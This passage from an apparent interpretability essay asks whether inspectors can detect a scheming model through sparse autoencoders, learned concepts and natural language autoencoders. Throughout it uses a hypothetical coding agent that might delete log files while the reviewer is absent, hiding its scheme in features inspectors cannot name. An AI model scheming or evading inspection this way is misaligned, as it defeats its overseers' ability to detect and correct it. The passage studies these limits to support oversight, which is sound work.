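A larger scorer did only slightly better, at 44 percent. This shows that a label can be good enough to recognize a feature's typical examples and still leave out most of the information the feature carries. The features may still be intelligible, because even people who know exactly what "irony" means will disagree about how ironic a sentence is.

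Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for a feature's label. They rate the evidence as weak if the label only fits some selected examples, and moderate if it also predicts where the feature will fire or stay silent in new text. Strong evidence requires difficult counterexamples and a description that doesn't fit similar features equally well. To test the label "apologies", researchers might try "a sorry state of affairs", which contains the word "sorry" but no apology.

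### Activation that no feature accounts for

The error in a sparse autoencoder's copy of an activation,

e = h − ĥ

has no label because it belongs to no feature. To measure how much this matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in their small model with the rebuilt versions. With 4,096 features, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent.

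The loss can be much more serious in a large model. EleutherAI cites work by Gao and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's output, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 90 percent less computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed information that was important for predicting text.

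Researchers know much less about what the error contains. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of increasingly rare features, each of which would explain a little more of it. If so, much of the error could be ordinary concepts that rarely come up, such as the rules of a minor sport.

Part of the error may also come from the autoencoder's settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50. The underlying features were equally simple in both cases, so a large error is weak evidence for alien concepts. But if a model had an alien variable that the autoencoder failed to learn, that variable would be in this error, where no naming test could find it.

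Researchers can still account for the error. When they edit a feature, they can add e back in so that the edit is the only change to what the rest of the network receives. Some also include the error as a separate item when they trace which parts of a network influence an output. If an unexplained part strongly affected what an agent did with a log file, inspectors would at least know which part to investigate.

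### Random networks also have features with names

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the usual labeling method to networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized networks and scored labels for 100 features from each. The scores were often similar to those for the trained models, though the difference was clearer in the smallest models.

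A random network can have features with good labels because a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and even random layers preserve some trace of that list. An autoencoder can pick up the trace left by "file", for example, and the label "the word 'file'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control in which a word got a new random list each time it appeared, and the labels' scores fell to about chance.

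Their trained models did have richer features. In later layers, a typical feature responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if it stood for something more abstract, while features in the random networks still responded to one word or a few. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model, many of the resulting features also responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of the rest.

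So a high score may largely reflect regularities already in the text before the model learned anything. Such features are not evidence of whether people share the concepts a model acquires in training, so a fair count would have to leave them out or compare the result with a random network's.

### Features with clear names but no effect

A feature can also match a concept that the model clearly needs and still have no effect on what the model does. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They had written the languages' rules, so they knew which quantities a model had to track.

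One of the languages was arithmetic with each operator written before its arguments. After "plus 3", the model has to supply one more expression, and after "plus times 3", two more. A model that writes valid sequences must therefore keep some kind of count of the expressions still needed. Menon and colleagues found a feature that fired exactly when one more expression was needed, which looked like part of the mechanism for keeping that count.

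They then held this feature at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum while the model completed a sequence. If the model used the feature to count, this should have made it stop too early or too late. But in their examples, the model added exactly the four or eight expressions needed at every setting. They also found a feature for adjectives in a simple form of English, and changing it had essentially no effect on how many adjectives the model wrote or on whether its sentences were grammatical.

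The model was probably keeping count somewhere else, and the feature only reflected the result. Menon and colleagues used tiny models, and their results depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoders. Changing the training to favor features with causal effects often produced such features. The experiments on refusal show that features in other models do influence behavior. But Menon and colleagues' result makes it unsafe to assume that a model uses a concept just because inspectors have found a matching feature.

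Interventions can also mislead when they work. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, so it didn't reveal how the model usually reached its answer.

### Why searches keep finding familiar concepts

Suppose model A has 1,000 features that people can name, and model B has 700 of these and 300 that people can't name. A team trains 50 probes for human concepts that both models have, and all 50 work in both. This result would be equally likely if model B lacked the 300 features that people can't name, so it gives no evidence about whether they exist.

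Sparse autoencoders should do better, because their training involves no human labels. If the team sampled features from the two models at random, it would fail to name about 30 percent of model B's. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers commonly judge such methods by whether the resulting features can be given coherent labels. Researchers are then less likely to keep using methods that produce unreadable features, and they may also drop features that are hard to test, as Tian and colleagues did with four fifths of their sample. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the literature is not an "unbiased census" of what models represent.

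Researchers can also overestimate the number of unfamiliar features, because some that seem to follow no rule have a simple description. Bricken and colleagues found three features that responded to base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. One fired on letters and another on digits, but the third had no obvious pattern. When the team decoded the strings, they found that it fired on those that encoded readable text.

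Some features are hard to understand from their inputs but easy to understand from their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one whose examples had no simple common theme and whose label did poorly in the detection test, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation. In their tests, features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects than features with high scores. Researchers who looked only at inputs would have counted some of these features as unnamable.

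### Unfamiliar shapes with familiar contents

Researchers can also miss a familiar concept because they expect it to have a different shape. Sparse autoencoders look for straight directions, and the circle of weekdays isn't one. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and a model can place day k at the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

which puts the seven days at equal distances around a circle. To add four days, the model only needs to turn the circle by four sevenths of a full rotation, so Friday becomes Tuesday. Engels and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues cite, found that models do use such circles in calculations.

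An inspector who looked for a single direction that means "later in the week" would not find one, because the days form a circle in which Sunday is next to Monday.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, gives another example. Language models represent how many characters they have written on the current line as a position along a smooth curve, which helps them predict the next line break in fixed-width text. People rarely count the characters in a line, but they would easily understand what the variable means.

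Goodfire's researchers also found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 features, with automatic labels that included "Words beginning with 'Hor'", human evolutionary history and the boundaries between tags in web code. Rhyme did not appear in any of the 23 labels. A naming test could have counted many of these labels as successes, even though together they did not describe the concept the model had learned.

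Shape also matters for interventions. Goodfire studied a simple model that predicted the movement of a car on a hill, and found that the model represented the car's position as a curve in its activations. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly up and down. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the predicted image or made the car jump to another place. An inspector who saw only the second result might have decided that the variable made no sense.

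Feature 4,117 is the opposite case, and the one that matters for premise 1. It is a single direction, the simplest shape a feature can have, but inspectors still can't tell what it represents.

### How to make an unbiased count

To estimate how much of a model's thinking is unfamiliar, researchers would have to choose what to examine before they knew whether they could name it. They could measure how much each structure in the network affects the output, then draw a random sample in which a structure with ten times the effect is ten times as likely to be chosen. The sample should include curves and parts of the autoencoder's error as well as single features. To check that the effects were specific, the researchers would compare them with the effects of random changes of the same size.

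People would try to name the structures only after that, using both the inputs that activate them and the effects of changing them. The labels would have to work on new text at every activation strength and do better than labels taken from other structures. Menon's adjective feature would probably not be in such a sample, since changing it has almost no effect.

Suppose researchers drew 400 structures this way and named 340 of them. They could give people more time with the other 60 and practice on labeled examples, and people might learn to recognize 45 of the 60. The remaining 15 would be 3.75 percent of the sample, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Because of how the researchers chose the sample, this percentage would estimate the share of the model's measured causal effect that ran through structures people couldn't learn to recognize.

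The result would still depend on how the researchers divided the network into structures. If they broke the rhyme curve into 23 pieces, some pieces might look unlearnable only because they were fragments of the curve. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that several independent methods recover and whose effects are stable while the labels people give them keep changing. That would rule out many structures that appear only because of the method used to find them.

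### What the numbers mean for premise 1

The measurements make it very unlikely that current models use mostly alien concepts. If they did, Tian and colleagues could hardly have found good labels for 65 percent of the features they tested, even allowing for labels that only name a word. But premise 1 requires far fewer alien concepts. If people could name 99.9 percent of the features in a dictionary of a million, 1,000 would still be unnamed, and a scheme might need only one of them.

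The unnamed features and the unexplained error also provide little support for premise 1. Whenever researchers in these studies have worked out what a puzzling feature was, it has turned out to be something people can understand, such as readable text encoded in base64. That record is biased, because a truly alien feature would remain unsolved. Even so, it means that an unnamed feature is more likely to be badly described, badly separated or rare than alien.

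The models in these studies are also small by current standards, while premise 1 is about capable ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites Bereska and Gavves's warning that features may become harder to interpret as models grow larger and more complex, a possibility that extrapolating from a one-layer model can't confirm or rule out.

The choice of text is also a problem, as the choice of pictures was in the tests of convergence. Researchers usually collect examples from web pages and books. A variable that is active only when a password appears and the reviewer is absent might be active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens of that text. In that case, Tian and colleagues' procedure would have dropped it before anyone tried to name it.

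## Unfamiliar machine concepts that people have learned to understand

Premise 3 is that inspectors would fail to learn the missing concept, but people may be able to learn a concept that nobody can name today. Researchers have tried to understand what networks have learned in settings from simple arithmetic to championship chess. They have often succeeded, though the easiest cases contained very little that was alien.

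### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. There, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network saw 30 percent of all possible pairs in training and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it could not just have memorized the answers.

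The network adds by rotation, as other models do with the days of the week. It uses five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to ka/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the number 100 corresponds to 1,400/113 turns, which is 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2°, after subtracting the whole turns. The number 50 leaves 22/113, or 70.1°. The sum should therefore be at 66/113, or 210.3°.

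The network represents angles by their cosines and sines, which it combines with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 100 and 50, this gives

(−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network converts this angle back to a number by comparing it with the angle C of every possible answer. It computes cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if the angles match. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998 because it is only 1/113 of a turn away on this circle. The other frequencies separate the two. With k = 35, for instance, 45 is almost opposite the correct answer's angle and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the total score would be 5 for 37 and about 1.4 for 45.

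The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. This is about as well as anyone has understood a trained network, but every step in the network's method was already familiar to mathematicians, and only its use for addition was a surprise. Others could then look for the method elsewhere, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that generates images.

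Networks that multiply modulo 113 looked much stranger. Earlier studies found that they used all frequencies, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that researchers had been listing the numbers in the wrong order. The powers of 3 modulo 113 run through every number from 1 to 112, so each number has an exponent. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. The network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents, which it does by rotation. When the numbers were listed by exponent, 496 of its 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

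An inspector who had seen only the first analysis might have reported 512 alien neurons. One idea was enough to correct this, but someone had to know the relevant algebra and that the network was multiplying.

### A familiar quantity in an unexpected role

A network may also rely on a well-understood feature that nobody thought to check. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a case involving Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente used it to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal.

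Probes showed that the model's activations contained both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the classifier's output back to individual features. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

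Goodfire then tested whether fragment length could identify patients without the large model. It fitted a simple classifier to 11 measurements of fragment length from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from another study. The score was how often the classifier would rank a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. Fragment length scored 0.78 and methylation 0.55. With so few people, the first figure is very uncertain (95 percent interval 0.56 to 0.95). Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples rather than the disease.

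Feature 4,117, the unexplained feature in the coding agent, might also have a simple meaning. If it tracked how many minutes had passed since a person last typed, inspectors would understand it as soon as someone thought to compare its activity with that time. They would still have to work out why the agent used it, just as Goodfire doesn't yet know why fragment length would predict Alzheimer's.

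### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from examples

Chess is a harder test because the ideas were unfamiliar to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* probed its activations and found that it had still learned many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that human players lacked.

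AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the activation in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the activation in a worse one. Such a direction measures something that the better plan has more of. They also kept the entries of v small in total, which leaves most of them at zero.

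They then discarded more than 98 percent of the candidates in two steps. First, they kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which practiced on some positions and had to find the right moves in others. This removed 97.6 percent. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because these didn't appear to be specific to AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters therefore saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. The 97.6 percent figure isn't an estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, because many of the rejected candidates may have been well-known ideas or flukes that fitted a single position.

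Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. The first went from 0 of 12 correct to 5 of 12, the second from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, the third from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 percent after. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

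Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Four players are a small sample, and seeing the solutions may simply have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves. To address a similar doubt about the weaker network, the researchers also trained it on random positions, which helped it less. They did not run that comparison with the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the extra move wasn't wasted. White could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. A second puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn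 sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

People may therefore be able to learn a machine concept from examples even if nobody can put it into words. An inspector might learn feature 4,117 this way and recognize it reliably, but have trouble explaining it in a report.

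### New words for a model's behavior

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain a concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word to describe the desired answer, and an answer that showed some behavior, such as flattery. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

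Gemma could have made up a meaning for a new word, so the researchers tested each description by substituting it for the word in prompts. If the description is "full of compliments", asking for an answer full of compliments should produce flattery. Across seven behaviors, the trained words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the target behavior. Detailed descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent.

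Single-word synonyms did much worse on average, but one had a large effect. After learning a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym. Hewitt and colleagues thought this was odd, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model that had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have similar effects on models, even though people see them as unrelated.

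"Lack" is evidence that models associate words in ways people don't, but it produces brevity, which everyone understands. Some of the other odd synonyms may partly reflect where training began. Training for the flattery word started from the numbers for "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", which are all close to "single". The starting point would not explain why "lack" also worked on Gemini.

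Another of the new words came closer to a concept that people lack. It stood for answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that a person could hardly judge by reading them. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt gave five examples instead. People can therefore use a word to request something they can't recognize themselves.

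Inspectors could try this on feature 4,117. They would collect commands the agent writes with the feature intact and with it removed, train a word on the difference, and ask the agent what the word means. If it answered "leaving no record", they could replace the word with that phrase and see whether the agent wrote the same commands. But "keeping the folder tidy" might produce many of the same commands, so a description could pass the test without revealing the agent's purpose.

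### Useful features that people cannot see

People have had less success understanding adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and "incomprehensible to humans".

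In one experiment, they altered pictures so that a classifier misclassified them, then relabeled each picture to match the classifier's answer. A photograph of a dog might get the label "cat" because of changes that a person would barely notice. The pictures looked mislabeled to people, but a new network trained only on them could still classify ordinary photographs. The changes must have contained something that is also present in photographs of real cats.

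The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), suggests two reasons why people miss these patterns. Human eyes may not be sharp enough, or human minds may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. The second reason would directly support premise 3, but the first would add little support because a computer could make the pattern visible. Buckner also asks whether people would want to use these patterns if they could recognize them. For example, a pattern might predict "cat" only because of how people photograph cats, so learning it would teach someone more about the photographs than about cats.

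Later work has made the nature of these patterns less clear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with features people recognize, and so may be more interpretable than they look, while others are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than any useful pattern.

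Seven years after the original experiment, researchers still disagree about how much there is to understand. Of all the cases here, this one gives premise 3 the most support, though it shows only that people haven't learned these features, not that they can't. A fairer test would let people practice on thousands of labeled examples, as the grandmasters practiced on puzzles.

### Proofs that nobody has read

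Mathematicians had a related problem in the fall of 2026, when AI systems produced proofs faster than people could understand them. One proof settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts understood the proof within two weeks of its announcement. They had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones.

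The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November, is much harder to read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read through its 17 million lines of code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The main obstacle may be length. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge suspects most of the proof is unnecessary. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador) adds that mathematicians have so far found only existing kinds of mathematics in it.

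Mathematicians can trust the theorem anyway, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the community ran the proof through a checker that is itself formally verified. People can also read the theorem even if they can't follow the proof. An activation doesn't state anything, so there is no claim for a person to read or a program to check.

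This matters if inspectors use AI to help them read a network. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts how Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol wrote the first paper about another AI proof, from September. They had machines decipher the proof, then checked the results against its formal certificate. Inspectors who asked an AI to explain feature 4,117 would have no such certificate and could check the explanation only against what the feature does.

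### What inspectors would have to work with

These successes are a selected sample, as are the features that people have named, and the teams behind them knew what their networks were for. Without knowing the task, Nguyen would have had no reason to order the numbers by powers of 3. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because it plays better than any human. Inspectors know that the coding agent is supposed to manage files. But if it is scheming, managing files is only part of what it is doing, and inspectors who assume it is doing nothing else might find noise, as happened in the first analyses of multiplication.

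Inspectors are better placed to test whether they have learned a feature, because they can run the agent as often as they like and record the feature's value each time. They could study 200 commands labeled with those values, then predict which of 100 new commands activate the feature. If half of them do, guessing would get about 50 right and rarely more than 60, so a score of 80 would show real learning even if nobody could put the concept into words.

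That still wouldn't tell them whether the feature was part of a scheme. Goodfire could compare its features with medical diagnoses, but nobody has a list of when a new model was and wasn't scheming. Researchers can make such a list for a model they deliberately trained to misbehave, though another model might scheme using different concepts.

Time may be the greatest difficulty. Each grandmaster studied only three or four concepts. If an inspector could learn one feature per working day, learning a dictionary of a million features would take about 4,000 years. Inspectors would have to choose which features to learn, but they couldn't keep only the concepts that are easiest to teach, as Schut and colleagues did, because a scheme might depend on one that is harder to teach.

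Goodfire's approach suits inspectors better because it traced a single output back to nine features. If the agent has already deleted a suspicious log file, inspectors could trace the delete command the same way and spend a day on each of the nine features that mattered most, finishing within the two weeks before a release. If the agent is waiting for a better opportunity, inspectors have no command to trace and might never study the one feature they needed to learn.

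## Translating activations into words

Inspectors who have to learn a model's features one at a time will run out of time, so a tool that turned any activation into English would help them greatly. Anthropic published two such tools in 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of an activation. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. If either tool could put an unfamiliar concept into words, it would badly weaken premise 3, that no translation would give inspectors the missing concept.

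A reporter trained on people's answers to questions about the world can become a human simulator. Neither tool is trained that way, but both depend on human words in other ways, and it is unclear what either would show if a model used a concept that humans have no word for.

### How an NLA learns to describe an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads z, and nothing else, and produces an activation AR(z). Training tries to minimize the average of

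‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is also the first term in the loss of a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that the information has to pass through a text and not through a list of numbered features.

The team scores an NLA by the fraction of variance it explains:

1 − (average error of the NLA ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, it explains 70 percent of the variance.

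A fresh copy of a language model writes nonsense at first when it is given an activation in place of a word, because it wasn't trained on such input. The team therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text, what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. After the warm start, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance.

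Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer on new activations, making it more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely approximate h. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. This can happen because the score depends on whether the reconstructor can decode the text, not on whether a person can read it.

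### Evidence that the descriptions carry real information

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a person wrote late at night about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. The researchers would probably not have found this by asking a specific question, because nobody suspected that the model was guessing the user's native language.

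The team also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behavior would change to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme on "mouse" or "house".

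That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The setup was fragile, and the original behavior did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model. Still, the two experiments are decent evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

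### False claims

Many claims in the descriptions are also wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about people, places and other named things, and 24 percent of claims about details.

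Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and trusted a claim more when it recurred over several neighboring tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

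All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Suppose an NLA describes the coding agent as "wondering whether the reviewer will open the log". An inspector would have no passage to compare this with, and would be relying on a tool whose details are usually wrong when someone can check them.

### Whether good reconstruction forces true descriptions

A higher score might be expected to make the descriptions truer, since a false description should be a poor guide to the activation. The mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Take any NLA and any rule π that exchanges descriptions in pairs, for example "the reviewer is away" with "the soup is cold". Build a second NLA whose verbalizer writes π(z) wherever the first one writes z, and whose reconstructor undoes the exchange before it starts. The second reconstructor produces

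AR′(π(z)) = AR(z)

so the error is the same for every activation. One NLA reports on the reviewer and the other on soup, and the loss cannot separate them.

Training might never produce the second NLA, because both halves begin as language models in which "reviewer" already has a meaning, and the warm start pushes them further toward sensible text. To test how much the warm start matters, researchers retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and changed only Claude's summaries.

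For one NLA's warm start, the researchers told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the text traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the warm start, this NLA explained 33 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent for one that began with normal summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had almost closed, with the first NLA at 68 percent and the second at 70 percent.

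The descriptions had hardly become more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new passages. The share of true claims rose from 0.08 percent to 0.7 percent in the NLA with the false start and fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent in the normal one.

In another run, every one of Claude's summaries ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and reinforcement learning removed it from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can be useful to the reconstructor, and training creates no pressure to remove it.

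Part of the explanation is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and that word carries a lot of information about the activation at that position. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which covers the last word, explained 67 percent of the variance.

The false details can also encode information about the activation. In an experiment with a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the explained variance by 22 percentage points on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 7. In one description, replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" with "Austin" made the reconstruction collapse. The reconstructor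 had evidently learned what the verbalizer tended to write for each kind of activation, true or not.

Further training added an extra reward for descriptions whose names and numbers appear in the text. The share of names and numbers that did so rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the explained variance stayed at about 41 to 42 percent. So descriptions that differ greatly in accuracy can be equally good for reconstructing activations.

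Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests do little to reveal false statements, because a false statement stays false when it is paraphrased or translated.

The results are less damning than they look for two reasons. First, the Qwen models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, whose NLA made far more accurate claims, even though it explained less of the variance (about 61 percent) than the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Second, a claim can be false about the text but true about the activation, for instance if the model expected a list of grains that never came. But almost any false claim could be defended this way, and a description that no evidence could count against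 is of little use to an inspector.

### Mathematics problems with known steps

Researchers have also tested NLAs on a kind of thinking that people understand well. They gave about 900 school competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and required an immediate answer with no written working, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the network. They then ran each model's NLA on the activation just before the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade whether the description gave the method, the intermediate values and the answer.

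Some descriptions were impressive. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description from Gemma's NLA included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description included the general formula and the answer, 20. Most descriptions were much less coherent. They often included the model's answer, but among several other numbers, with no sign of which was the answer.

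Gemma's mistakes were a harder test, because the NLA can't get a wrong answer by solving the problem correctly. Gemma answered 763 problems incorrectly. About 3 percent of the descriptions hinted at what had gone wrong, and only two showed it at all clearly. One of the two was for a problem that asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them.

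When the researchers edited that description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6. The control results weaken this evidence. Across 65 promising cases, such edits corrected 11 answers, and edits taken from a different problem corrected 10. Claude could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

This raises the main doubt about all these descriptions, which is that the verbalizer may make up the steps between problem and answer. It is a language model too, so it can do this if it can recover roughly what the problem was and roughly what the answer will be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The reconstruction score can't show whether that happened here. Among 39 easier problems that Qwen got right, only 10 reconstructions were closer to the true activation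 than one fixed average for such problems. Much of the error was a constant offset, and after the researchers corrected for it, most reconstructions beat the average. Even so, Qwen's NLA was barely sensitive to a change in a problem's key number.

If an NLA has this much trouble with 12 + 3 = 15, it can't yet reliably expose a concept that humans don't have. The NLAs for Anthropic's own models may be considerably better, but nobody has published the same test for them.

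### How the Jacobian lens reads an activation

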